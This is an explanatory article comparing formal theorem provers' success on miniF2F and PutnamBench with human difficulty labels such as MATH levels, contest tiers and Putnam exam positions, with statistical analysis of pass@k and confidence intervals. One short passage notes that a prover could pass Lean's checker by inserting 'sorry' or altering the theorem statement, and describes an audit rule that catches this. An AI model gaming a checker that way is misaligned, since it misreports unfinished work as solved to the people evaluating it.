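# Formal theorem provers and human-assigned problem difficulty: how success rates compare

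## Provers, benchmarks and the ways humans label difficulty

A formal theorem prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a language whose every step a computer can check. Most current provers write in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for stating theorems precisely and checking proofs of them. Lean has a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems, called Mathlib. Researchers test provers mostly on school exercises and competition problems, which already have difficulty labels meant for people. The label may be a level from 1 to 5, the rank of the contest, the problem's place in the exam paper, or the share of contestants who solved it. Researchers can use these labels to check whether the problems that people find hard are also the ones that provers fail to solve.

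### From statement to verdict

A prover starts from a formal statement, which is the problem translated into Lean's language. It writes a proof, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects it. There is no partial credit. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *miniF2F*, give a compact example, problem 11 of the 2000 AMC 12, an American high-school contest. The contest paper takes two non-zero real numbers with ab = a − b and asks which of five listed values a/b + b/a − ab can have. In Lean, with a proof, it looks like this:

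```
theorem amc12_2000_p11
  (a b : ℝ)
  (h₀ : a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0)
  (h₁ : a * b = a - b) :
  a / b + b / a - a * b = 2 :=
begin
  field_simp [h₀.1, h₀.2],
  simp only [h₁, mul_comm, mul_sub],
  ring,
end
```

Everything above "begin" is the statement, which declares two real numbers, names the hypotheses h₀ and h₁, and makes the claim. The proof consists of three tactics, commands that carry out a step or a whole calculation automatically. The tactic `field_simp` clears the fractions, which is allowed because h₀ rules out zero. Then `simp only` rewrites the result with h₁ and two rules of algebra, and `ring` confirms that the two sides are the same polynomial. Lean tracks what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. The "begin" and "end" belong to an older version, Lean 3. A student would write the two fractions as (a² + b²)/ab, use a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (ab)²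 + 2ab, and cancel everything except 2. The student also had to find the 2, which the formal statement already includes, and such differences in wording can change how hard a problem is.

Tactics can automate much of a proof. Lean's `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, proves in one line that if a² + b² = 2 then ab ≤ 1, once the prover supplies three hints: the squares of a, b and a − b are not negative. GPT-f, an early neural prover, found that line. It found no proof in Metamath, a proof language without tactics, where the argument takes a very large number of small steps. Zheng and colleagues report that over the whole miniF2F test set, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the statements in Lean with a single attempt each and 1.3% in Metamath, although the problems' human difficulty was the same in both languages. They hypothesize that the gap is mainly due to tactics.

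Passing Lean's checker isn't enough to show that a prover has solved a problem, because Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and a prover could also alter the statement. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) uses a careful rule: the file must build, the theorem statement must be unchanged, and an audit must find no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Provers usually get more than one try. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts gives a valid proof. To estimate it, evaluators run N attempts on each problem, with N at least k, count the number c that succeed, and average the following quantity over all problems:

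$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the N, all fail. With two successes in ten attempts, a problem contributes 0.2 to pass@1 and 0.78 to pass@5.

The difficulty gradient, the fall in a prover's pass rate from problems labelled easier to problems labelled harder, depends on k. Suppose a prover succeeds in half of its attempts at an easy problem and in one of twenty at a harder one. At k = 1 the gap is 45 percentage points. At k = 64 the chances of success are almost 100% and about 96%, so the gradient nearly disappears even though the prover is no better. The gradient is even harder to interpret for the many recent systems that limit time rather than the number of attempts (*MerLean-Prover* allows four hours per problem).

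### Two benchmarks

miniF2F is the older and easier of the two main benchmarks. Its test set has 244 problems: 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 15 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 45 from the AMC contests, 130 from a large dataset of competition problems called MATH, and 34 custom exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. The MATH problems are all algebra or number theory, with 25 at each of levels 1 to 4 and 30 at level 5. These are small groups. One AIME problem more or less moves the AIME pass rate by almost seven points.

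*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) draws on the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It launched with 640 problems, and the current version has 672 in Lean, according to *Goedel-Architect* (2026). It includes analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra, which miniF2F leaves out. As of June 2026, *Goedel-Architect* describes miniF2F as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest provers solve almost every problem, while results on PutnamBench still vary considerably between provers. Success rates on a saturated benchmark no longer separate easier problems from harder ones, which also happens when k is large.

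Neither miniF2F nor PutnamBench is a representative sample of its source contests. Geometry and combinatorics are awkward to express in Lean, so miniF2F has few such problems, and only 68 of the 640 original PutnamBench problems are tagged geometry and 26 combinatorics. Zheng and colleagues also excluded word problems from miniF2F when translation was most of the difficulty. A difficulty label for a whole contest may therefore be less accurate for the problems that were formalized.

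### Who sets the labels, and for whom

| Label | Who sets it | Solvers in mind | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level, 1 to 5 | The dataset's makers, following Art of Problem Solving | Students of one school subject | None specified |
| Contest tier | The contest organisers | AMC: school students; AIME: high scorers on the AMC; IMO: national teams | AMC 10 and 12: 75 minutes for 25 questions; AIME: 3 hours for 15; IMO: 4.5 hours for 3, on each of two days |
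| Exam position, e.g. Putnam A1 to A6 | The problem setters, before the exam | Undergraduates | 3 hours for 6 problems, twice |
| Human solve rate | Nobody; it comes from the results | Whoever sat that paper | As in the contest |
| Art of Problem Solving rating, 1 to 10 | Users of a wiki | Contest students in general | Varies with the contest |
| MOHS rating, 0M to 50M | Evan Chen, an olympiad coach | Well-trained olympiad students | A 4.5-hour exam |

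Difficulty levels in the MATH dataset are relative to each subject. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave level 1 to the problems people find easiest within a subject and level 5 to the hardest, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. They also gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from 40%, for a student who dislikes mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time IMO gold medallist. These scores roughly indicate how hard the dataset is as a whole, but six people and 20 problems could hardly test the levels. The top level is also not very high. In *HARP*, a collection of 5,409 American contest problems rated on a six-level scale, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) found that most of the MATH level 5 problems that also appear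 in HARP are rated only 3 or 4 there.

Contest tiers rise in difficulty, but they overlap. *AMC 10*, from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company that trains students for contests, describes how high scorers on the AMC 10 and 12 go on to the AIME, on the path to the American IMO team. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* gives the first five AIME problems a difficulty of 3 and the harder problems among the last five on the AMC 12 a difficulty of 4.5 to 6. The last AIME problems get a 6, which is where the easiest IMO problems begin. A prover that does better on AMC than on AIME problems is therefore following an order of difficulty that holds on average but has many exceptions.

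A problem's position in an exam is a finer measure of difficulty, but it reflects the setters' prediction, which can be checked only once contestants have submitted their answers. The Putnam's organisers arrange each session in roughly ascending order of difficulty, and the AoPS Wiki accordingly rates problems 1 and 2 at 7, 3 and 4 at 8, and 5 and 6 at 9. The IMO has a similar convention, in which problems 1 and 4 are meant to be the easiest and 3 and 6 the hardest.

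The human solve rate is a measurement, but it can reflect more than a problem's difficulty. For IMO 2009 problem 6, *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) calculates from the official results a mean score of 0.168 out of 7, with 540 contestants on zero, so the problem was clearly hard. Solve rates are harder to interpret for problems 2 and 3 of IMO 2017, which had mean scores of 2.304 and 0.042. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates them equally hard. In his account, generous marking inflated the scores on problem 2, which also took up time that students needed for problem 3. Many of his own students solved problem 3 when they met it alone, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Contestants work on three problems in one sitting, so a problem's solve rate does seem to depend partly on the other two. One way to avoid this is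 to collect attempts at single problems, as Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* does, with ratings similar to the Elo system in chess.

An expert who has worked the problems can rate their difficulty instead of measuring it. Chen's scale goes up in steps of 5M. A 5M problem is the easiest that could appear at the IMO, a 25M problem fits comfortably as problem 2 or 5, a 40M problem is too hard for either position, and a 50M problem is one that perhaps fewer than five contestants would solve. Chen insists that the ratings are personal opinion. In *MOHS was a mistake* (Chen, 2024), he recalls that he wanted to help beginners and coaches find suitable practice, and complains about how badly students think when they argue over difficulty. Researchers use the scale anyway because it rates individual problems, whereas the AoPS scale rates blocks of a contest. Epoch AI, a research organisation,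 has combined the two scales. AIME problems get ratings from 2 to 6, while problems from the IMO and the USA's national olympiad get a 7 if Chen rated them 5M to 15M, an 8 for 20M to 35M, and a 9 for 40M to 50M.

### Group trend and item-level agreement

The claim that provers find hard what humans find hard can mean two things. It can mean a group trend, in which the average pass rate falls with each harder label. It can also mean item-level agreement, in which ranking individual problems by difficulty gives much the same order for provers as for people.

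A prover's success rate can differ clearly between easy and hard problems even when the labels only weakly predict which individual problems it solves. Suppose a prover solves 70 of 100 problems labelled easy and 50 of 100 labelled hard. If one problem is drawn at random from each group, the prover solves exactly one of the two in half of such pairs, and in 30% of those it solves the one labelled hard. The correlation between label and success over all 200 problems is only about 0.2.

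Problems that humans label as harder also tend to be harder for models, though the clearest figures come from language models that answer in ordinary mathematical prose, not from formal provers. Yue and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on HARP and found that accuracy fell as the difficulty level rose for nearly all of them. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the human labels of 500 HARP problems with the share of eight other models that got each problem wrong. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.354 for these problems and 0.535 for a separate set of 500 AMC problems. Crude measurement must explain part of the shortfall, because HARP has only six levels, taken from guidance about whole contests, and eight models can produce only nine different error rates, so many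 problems tie.

Grouping problems does not guarantee a clear trend either. *RIDE* (2025) sorted 2,000 questions by AoPS rating and averaged the accuracy of 35 models at each rating, but the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.52. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) found a much smoother trend in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, which uses a site of computational puzzles that records how long people take. They measured human difficulty by the geometric mean of the five fastest solving times. When they binned the problems, an exponential decline of success with human time fitted well, with a median R² of 0.92 (R² is the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for). For individual problems they fitted a different quantity, the number of tokens a model spends per correct answer, and R² was often between 0.4 and 0.6. The two figures are not directly comparable,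 but binning makes a fit look better because it averages out the scatter within each bin.

Some causes of that scatter can be guessed from the labels. Chen counts tedious detail towards difficulty, so a long but routine calculation can earn a high rating even though a prover may solve it with one call to `ring`. He also assumes that students have not met specialised theorems that would make a problem trivial. His example is the combinatorial Nullstellensatz, a result about polynomials, for IMO 2007 problem 6. A model trained on a large share of written mathematics has very likely read that theorem. Having to write proofs in Lean, by contrast, can make problems harder for a model than their labels suggest. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve olympiad problems in natural language but did far worse on them in Lean, even with 128 attempts per problem, and identifies writing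 valid Lean code as the bottleneck. If such effects occur about equally often at every difficulty level, they cancel in the averages, so the group trend survives even though the order of individual problems is scrambled. If they are concentrated at one level, they distort the trend too.

Individual people's results do not always match the difficulty labels either. Chen remarks that in most years somebody scores 0, 0 and 7 on one day of an olympiad, missing both easier problems and solving the hard one. A single contestant's results would therefore also correlate imperfectly with the human average, so a modest correlation for a prover is informative only when compared with the same figure for individual humans.

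## miniF2F: results by MATH level and contest tier

Of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set, 130 have a MATH level and another 80 have a contest tier. The most detailed results by level are from 2021, when provers still failed on many problems at every level. By 2025 the best provers solved nearly all the MATH problems, and their success rates still differed between easier and harder problems only across the contest tiers.

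### Results by MATH level in 2021

Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-f and the tidy baseline in Lean on problems of each level. The tidy baseline is a simple search program with no learned model. Their paper lists algebra and number theory separately, and this table adds them together.

| MATH level | GPT-f | 95% interval | tidy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 52–86% | 13 of 25 (52%) | 33–70% |
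| 2 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 30–67% | 8 of 25 (32%) | 17–52% |
| 3 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 41–77% | 10 of 25 (40%) | 23–59% |
| 4 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 23–59% | 5 of 25 (20%) | 9–39% |
| 5 | 5 of 30 (17%) | 7–34% | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3–26% |

The intervals treat each group as a random sample from all the problems of its level, and show which underlying pass rates are compatible with the count. They follow Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one for small groups. If a prover solves a share p̂ of n problems, the ends of the interval are

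$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

GPT-f's pass rate fell from 72% at level 1 to 17% at level 5. The intervals around these two rates don't overlap, so the overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between neighbouring levels are much less certain. GPT-f did better at level 3 than at level 2, even though level 3 is labelled harder. By Fisher's exact test, if two neighbouring levels were equally hard, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one would be about 15% for levels 1 and 2 and about 7% for levels 4 and 5. On the test set alone, no difference between neighbouring levels passes the usual 5% threshold.

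miniF2F also has a validation set with the same number of problems at each level. GPT-f learned its Lean from Mathlib and not from either half of the benchmark, so it is reasonable to pool the two. GPT-f then has 36 of 50, 24 of 50, 28 of 50, 20 of 50 and 9 of 60, or 72%, 48%, 56%, 40% and 15%. The probability of a chance gap drops to about 2% for the first step and below 1% for the last. With four steps under test, each one ought to pass a stricter threshold of 1.25%, and only the step from level 4 to level 5 does. Level 5 was clearly harder for GPT-f than level 4, and level 1 was probably easier than level 2. The results give no reliable order for levels 2, 3 and 4.

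The paper's text and table differ by one algebra problem for both GPT-f and the tidy baseline. The text gives GPT-f 51.4%, or 36 of 70 problems, but the table adds up to 35, or 50.0%. For the tidy baseline, the text gives 31.4%, or 22 problems, but the table adds up to 21. These differences don't affect the findings above. Zheng and colleagues also don't state how many attempts per problem the counts by level allow, but it must be more than one. With a single attempt per problem, GPT-f averaged only 60 successes on the whole test set, and the table shows 60 on the MATH problems alone.

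### A control that learned nothing

The tidy baseline has a fixed list of 17 tactics in order of priority. The top four, `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `ring_nf` and `norm_num`, handle inequalities, algebraic simplification and arithmetic. The program keeps a queue of unfinished proof states, ranked by the priority of the tactic that produced each one. It takes the first state, tries all 17 tactics on it, and adds every result that Lean returns without an error to the queue. It stops when it finds a proof or reaches a search limit. GPT-f worked under similar limits, with 16 suggested tactics per state, so the two systems differ mainly in where their tactics come from.

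This crude method solved 44 of the 244 test problems. It solved 23 of them in the first round of search, which tried each tactic once on the original statement, so each of those proofs was a single tactic. It found all 44 within eight rounds, and 128 rounds found no more. Similarly, *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) translates miniF2F into Dafny, a language whose verifier calls an automatic solver, and requires a written proof only where an empty one isn't enough.

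The tidy baseline's success rate also fell with difficulty, from 54% at level 1 to 30%, 28%, 18% and 10% at levels 2 to 5, with the test and validation sets pooled. Over those 260 problems, the correlation between level and success is −0.36 for GPT-f and −0.32 for tidy, so the labels predicted the successes of a fixed list of tactics almost as well as those of a neural network. Tidy also did worse outside MATH. On the test set, it solved 39 of the 130 MATH problems and only about 5 of the other 114, most of which come from contests.

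A falling pass rate alone doesn't show that a prover reasons somewhat like a student, or that it saw more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones during training. Neither explanation can apply to tidy, which has no training data. A simpler explanation is that problems at higher levels usually need more steps, or steps that the standard tactics don't cover. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that, with few exceptions, the problems GPT-f missed needed more than two non-trivial steps or an intermediate claim that was hard to come up with.

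The control isn't perfect, because people wrote the tactics and automated the kinds of step that mathematicians find routine. The list of tactics therefore reflects some human judgement about difficulty. The `tidy` results show that a gradient can appear without learning from human solutions, but not that it would appear in a system with no human influence.

According to Zheng and colleagues, GPT-f can solve every problem that tidy can, so subtracting tidy's count from GPT-f's gives the number of solved problems that needed the neural network. Among the problems that tidy failed on, GPT-f solved 9 of 23 (39%) at level 1, 9 of 35 (26%) at level 2, 14 of 36 (39%) at level 3, 11 of 41 (27%) at level 4 and 3 of 54 (6%) at level 5. The differences among levels 1 to 4 are no larger than chance would produce, so most of the decline in GPT-f's success rate over those levels seems to come from problems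 that simple automation could already solve. At level 5, by contrast, the neural network added very little.

### Contest tiers in 2025

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) gives a full breakdown of results by problem source for a 671-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prover had up to 8,192 attempts at each problem in the test set.

| Source | Test set | 95% interval | Validation set |
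|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 128 of 130 (98%) | 95–100% | 127 of 130 (98%) |
| AMC | 35 of 45 (78%) | 64–87% | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| AIME | 14 of 15 (93%) | 70–99% | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| IMO | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30–70% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Custom exercises | 30 of 34 (88%) | 73–95% | 34 of 34 (100%) |

The validation column isn't an independent test, because DeepSeek used those problems in training. Still, in both columns the prover did worst on the IMO problems, and it did better on MATH problems than on problems from any contest.

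The pass rate no longer falls with MATH level. Only two of the 130 MATH problems in the test set remained unsolved, both in number theory, and two failures are too few to show a trend across five levels. Four years earlier, the pass rate on the same problems had dropped by 55 percentage points across the five levels. The custom exercises, which have no difficulty label, had a lower pass rate on the test set than the AIME problems, but with only 34 and 15 problems respectively, the difference means little.

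A 50% pass rate on miniF2F's 20 IMO problems does not show how a prover would do on a modern IMO paper, because the problems are very uneven. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) notes that they date from 1959 to 2019, and that formal proofs in miniF2F range from one line to possibly more than a thousand. LEGO-Prover, a leading system when that paper appeared, proved only the first problem of the first IMO, which takes fewer than ten lines. Other systems were reported to have proved more, but the problems they proved were either from the 1960s or had simplified or faulty statements.

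### Four provers in 2026

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four newer and much smaller provers on the same test set. Two were their own, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and two were versions of Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 and 32 billion. All four solved the same 203 of the 244 problems, and none solved 22 of the others. IMO problems make up half of those 22 (11 problems) and AMC problems 27% (6 problems). These percentages understate the difference in failure rates between the two tiers, because the test set has more than twice as many AMC problems as IMO problems.

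| Problems | All four succeeded | Some succeeded | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO (20) | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| AMC (45) | 31 | 8 | 6 |
| All others (179) | 165 | 9 | 5 |

All four provers failed on 55% of the IMO problems (interval 34–74%), 13% of the AMC problems (6–26%) and 3% of the rest. The IMO and AMC intervals don't overlap, so these results are firmer evidence of a difference between the two tiers than the DeepSeek test results alone, whose intervals do overlap.

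The difference between tiers is an average, and it hides wide variation within the AMC row. Most AMC problems were easy for all four provers, but six were too hard for any of them, and it is impossible to tell which six from the tier alone.

The provers agreed with each other much more closely. Leang and colleagues don't state how many attempts this comparison allowed, but the counts fit 32 per problem. With 1,024 attempts, the larger Pythagoras-Prover alone solves about 226 problems, more than the 222 that the four provers solved between them. With 32 attempts, the smaller Pythagoras-Prover solves 210. In the comparison, it solved every problem that the smaller Goedel-Prover solved, plus seven more. That puts the smaller Goedel-Prover at 203, the same number that all four solved. If the budget was 32, the other three provers solved everything that the weakest one did.

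Some of this agreement may come from shared training data, because Leang and colleagues used the larger Goedel-Prover to generate many of their own models' training proofs. The four provers' results are therefore not four independent measurements of difficulty.

### Whether AIME problems are harder than AMC problems

The miniF2F results don't show that AIME problems are harder than AMC problems, although the AIME is the higher contest tier. DeepSeek's prover solved 93% of the AIME problems and 78% of the AMC problems in the test set, but 80% and 87% in the validation set. Across both sets, it solved 26 of 30 AIME problems (87%) and 74 of 90 AMC problems (82%). Each set has only 15 AIME problems, so neither difference is convincing. If the two tiers were equally hard, AIME would come out at least as far ahead as it did on the test set about one time in six.

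MiniF2F-ALF, an altered version of the test set with two variants of each problem, provides a little more evidence that AIME problems are not harder here than AMC problems. At least one of Leang and colleagues' four provers failed on about 4 of its 30 AIME variants and 27 of its 90 AMC variants.

Results on more recent contests are much lower. DeepSeek's researchers translated 15 algebra and number theory problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and their prover solved 6 of them with 512 attempts each. Fewer attempts can't explain much of the drop from 14 of 15, because the prover's pass rate on miniF2F as a whole rises by only about two points between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts. The miniF2F problems were already public in 2021, so their solutions may have been in the prover's training data, or the older problems may be easier.

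On these 15 problems, the prover's success rate roughly followed the order of the exam. It solved four of the five problems from positions 1 to 4 and two of the ten from positions 7 to 15. The difference is large, but different results on one or two problems would remove most of it.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) compares the tiers on a harder task. Another model first proposes several possible answers, and a small prover then has at most eight attempts to prove one. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts a proof of the correct answer. Depending on the pair of models, the success rate was 42–53% on a set of 500 MATH problems, 25–43% on the 2023 AMC, and at most 10% on the AIME of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Here the tiers follow the expected order. Part of the gap must come from the model that proposes answers, because the prover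 can't succeed if the correct answer isn't on the list.

The AIME does seem harder than the AMC for current systems on recent contests where they have to find the answer themselves. miniF2F has older problems, chosen because they were suitable for translation. Its formal statements also include the answer, which may help most on the AIME. The two tiers overlap in difficulty as well. Fifteen AIME problems are too few to tell these explanations apart.

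### How the number of attempts changes the gradient

If a prover succeeds on a problem with probability p at each independent attempt, then its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Extra attempts can widen or narrow the gap in success rates between an easy problem and a hard one. For example, they can widen it between a problem with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt and a much harder one with p = 0.0001.

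| Attempts (k) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 32 | 27% | 0.3% | 27 |
| 512 | 99% | 5% | 94 |
| 8,192 | 100% | 56% | 44 |
| 65,536 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Both problems look almost impossible with one attempt. With 512 attempts, one looks easy and the other still looks almost impossible, and with 65,536 both look easy. A problem is more likely than not to count as solved once p, its chance of being solved in a single attempt, is above roughly 0.7/k, where k is the number of attempts. That is about 1 in 50 for 32 attempts and 1 in 12,000 for 8,192. A pass rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p above a threshold set by the number of attempts.

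The DeepSeek table therefore shows that nearly all the MATH problems and about half of the IMO problems had a chance of success above roughly 1 in 12,000 on each attempt. Some of the MATH problems may still have been far harder for the prover than others, but the table can't show this because the prover had 8,192 attempts at each problem.

For real provers, p varies very widely between problems. DeepSeek's prover solved 61.9% of the test set with one attempt, 82.4% with 32, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. If every problem had the same 61.9% chance, five attempts would have solved 99% of them. Yet going from 1,024 attempts to 8,192 added only about six problems. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) reports that a different model solved 80.7% with 8,192 attempts, and *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* lists the same model at 52.9% with one attempt and 68.9% with 32. Both models solved a large group of problems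 within a few attempts and others only after thousands.

Allowing extra attempts only on unsolved problems can change the gap between tiers. During training, DeepSeek's prover solved 10 of the 15 AIME problems in the validation set. The researchers then gave it 8,192 attempts at everything still unsolved, and it solved two more AIME problems but no more AMC problems. This narrowed the gap between the two tiers from 20 percentage points to 7.

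ByteDance's Seed-Prover has several settings that use different amounts of computation, and its developers used the "heavy" setting on problems that were still unsolved (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). Harder problems therefore received more computation, which narrows any gap in final success rates between easy and hard problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set (99.6%) at the "medium" setting, with no fixed total for computation. The paper warns against ranking such results, because systems differ in their computing budgets, their versions of Lean and even their formal statements of the problems.

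With only one failure in 244 problems, the pass rate can no longer show how success varies with difficulty. The few remaining problems were still from the top tier. In its heavy setting, Seed-Prover proved IMO 1990 problem 3 but failed to prove a problem from the 2007 IMO shortlist, the list from which that year's exam problems were chosen.

When a system solves nearly every problem, the number of model calls it makes might still separate easier problems from harder ones. HILBERT, which combines Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2, scored 99.2% in September 2025. Jiang and colleagues report that on the problems it had to break into smaller parts, it averaged 548 calls to the reasoning model and 391 to the prover, and that the problem requiring the most calls took about 11,300 in all. Sorting those calls by MATH level and contest tier would show whether the system needs more of them for problems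 that people find harder.

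## PutnamBench: results by position in the exam

Each PutnamBench problem's name includes its position in the exam. For example, `putnam_1988_b1` is the first problem of the second session in 1988. Both sessions, A and B, are meant to get harder from problem 1 to problem 6, so A1 and B1 should be the easiest and A6 and B6 the hardest. Even the first problems are hard for most people who sit the exam. Each problem is worth up to 10 points, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that the median score is typically 0 out of 120.

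### Ax-Prover's results by position

Scores on PutnamBench are usually given only as totals, but Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, also report how the solved problems divide among the six positions. Their system gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean. The model sketches a proof in ordinary language and turns each step into a Lean statement with "sorry" in place of its proof. It then replaces each "sorry" with a proof, one by one, using Lean's error messages to fix mistakes. A separate agent checks the finished file.

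On PutnamBench, Ax-Prover ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made one attempt at each of 660 problems. Each attempt could use up to 400 model calls, so it was a much larger effort than one attempt by a prover that writes a whole proof at once, without feedback from Lean.

Breen and colleagues report 92 solved problems, of which 39% came from position 1, 25% from position 2, 16% from position 3, 9% from 4, 7% from 5 and 3% from 6. These percentages add up to 99. If they are rounded shares of 92, the only whole numbers that fit are 36, 23, 15, 8, 6 and 3, which add up to 91. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives Ax-Prover's score as 13.8%, which also matches 91 of 660 and not 92, but a difference of one problem does not affect what follows.

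The percentages are shares of the solved problems, not pass rates. Of the problems Ax-Prover solved, 39% were at position 1, but that doesn't mean it solved 39% of the problems at that position. Calculating a pass rate also requires the number of problems at each position, which neither Breen and colleagues nor Tsoukalas and colleagues report. The 63 exams from 1962 to 2024 each had two problems at each position, so no position can have more than 126 problems in the benchmark. The benchmark is missing 96 of the 756 exam problems. If the missing problems were spread evenly, each position would have 110.

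| Position | Problems solved (inferred) | Lowest possible pass rate | Pass rate with 110 problems per position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 29% | 33% | 25–42% |
| 2 | 23 | 18% | 21% | 14–29% |
| 3 | 15 | 12% | 14% | 8–21% |
| 4 | 8 | 6% | 7% | 4–14% |
| 5 | 6 | 5% | 5% | 3–11% |
| 6 | 3 | 2% | 3% | 1–8% |

Ax-Prover did much better at position 1 than at position 6, no matter which positions the missing problems came from. Its pass rate was at least 29% (36 of 126) at position 1 and at most 10% (3 of 30) at position 6. The 10% figure assumes that all 96 missing problems came from position 6, which would leave 30 there in the benchmark.

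The order of neighbouring positions is less certain. The pass rates at positions 1 and 2 would be equal if the benchmark had all 126 problems from position 1 and only about 80 from position 2, which would put nearly half of the missing problems at position 2. That seems unlikely but not impossible, because the benchmark has few geometry and probability problems, and those it omits may be more common at some positions. Chance could also explain the order. With 110 problems at each position, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 7% for a gap as large as the one between positions 1 and 2, and the evidence for a difference is even weaker for the other four pairs of neighbouring positions.

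The number of solved problems falls at all five steps, by about 40% on average. If position made no difference, six counts would appear in this exact order only about one time in 720, so the whole sequence is stronger evidence than any single step.

Position is still a fairly weak predictor of whether a prover will solve an individual problem. Ax-Prover failed on about two thirds of the problems at position 1, which should be the easiest, and solved nine problems at positions 5 and 6. With 110 problems per position, the correlation between position and success is about −0.29, slightly weaker than the −0.36 between MATH level and GPT-f's success on miniF2F. A low overall score limits how strong this correlation can be. Even if a prover solved 91 problems and all of them were at position 1, the correlation would be only −0.59.

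The exam's order also reflects difficulty on a somewhat different task. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Tsoukalas and colleagues included the correct answer in the formal statement when they tested provers. A problem may have been placed late in the session because its answer was hard to find, but the provers didn't have to find it.

### From one solved problem to all 672

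When PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, the methods its makers tried in Lean solved only 1988 B1. The problem is to prove that a product ab, with a and b both at least 2, can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 for positive integers x, y and z. The choice x = a − 1, y = b − 1, z = 1 works, and Lean's standard tactics can check the algebra. This first success came from an easy position in the exam, and Tsoukalas and colleagues count the problem among the easiest ever to appear on it.

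Eight months later, Tsoukalas posted failed proofs of the same problem by four newer language models: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1. All four had found a correct choice of x, y and z, and their proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the problem's mathematical difficulty. Two of them used the tactic `split`, which doesn't apply there, and R1 didn't introduce the hypotheses that a and b are at least 2. After Tsoukalas fixed a bug in the scoring code, none of the four models had solved more than one of the 657 problems then in the benchmark, which is too few for a breakdown by position to show anything.

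Tsoukalas suggested at the time that an agent able to revise its proofs over many rounds could take first place. Requena and colleagues later measured how much revision helps. On 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, the models they tested solved only about 5% with 20 separate attempts and no feedback. They also built a simple agent that receives Lean's error messages, keeps notes on its failures and searches Mathlib. With Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 50 rounds, it solved 54.7% of the whole benchmark in a single run. The feedback contributed more than the notes or the search. So some of the progress in the following table comes from letting models repair their Lean code, not only from better mathematical reasoning.

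| System | Solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (July 2024) | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| Self-play Theorem Prover (March 2025) | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 (13%) | 184 attempts |
| Ax-Prover | 91 or 92 of 660 | One attempt of up to 400 model calls |
| Seed-Prover | 329 (51%) | "Medium" setting |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 of 672 | Up to 10 days on an H20 chip |
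| Aleph Prover (January 2026) | 668 of 672 | Up to $1,000 in the last of three runs |
| Aleph Prover (August 2026) | 672 of 672 | Up to $500 more for the last few problems |

The score for Seed-Prover 1.5 combines two sources. Requena and colleagues report 87.9%, or 580 of 660 problems. Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph, lists 581 of 672 as the previous best in January 2026 without naming the system, which is presumably Seed-Prover 1.5.

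The right-hand column shows why the table isn't a fair ranking. Breen and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what Hilbert's average of 1,840 attempts counts, but guess that it refers to calls to the system's parts. In a forum discussion that Xue (2026) took part in, one commenter explains that k in pass@k stopped being well defined once models could call Lean, read the errors and decide when to submit.

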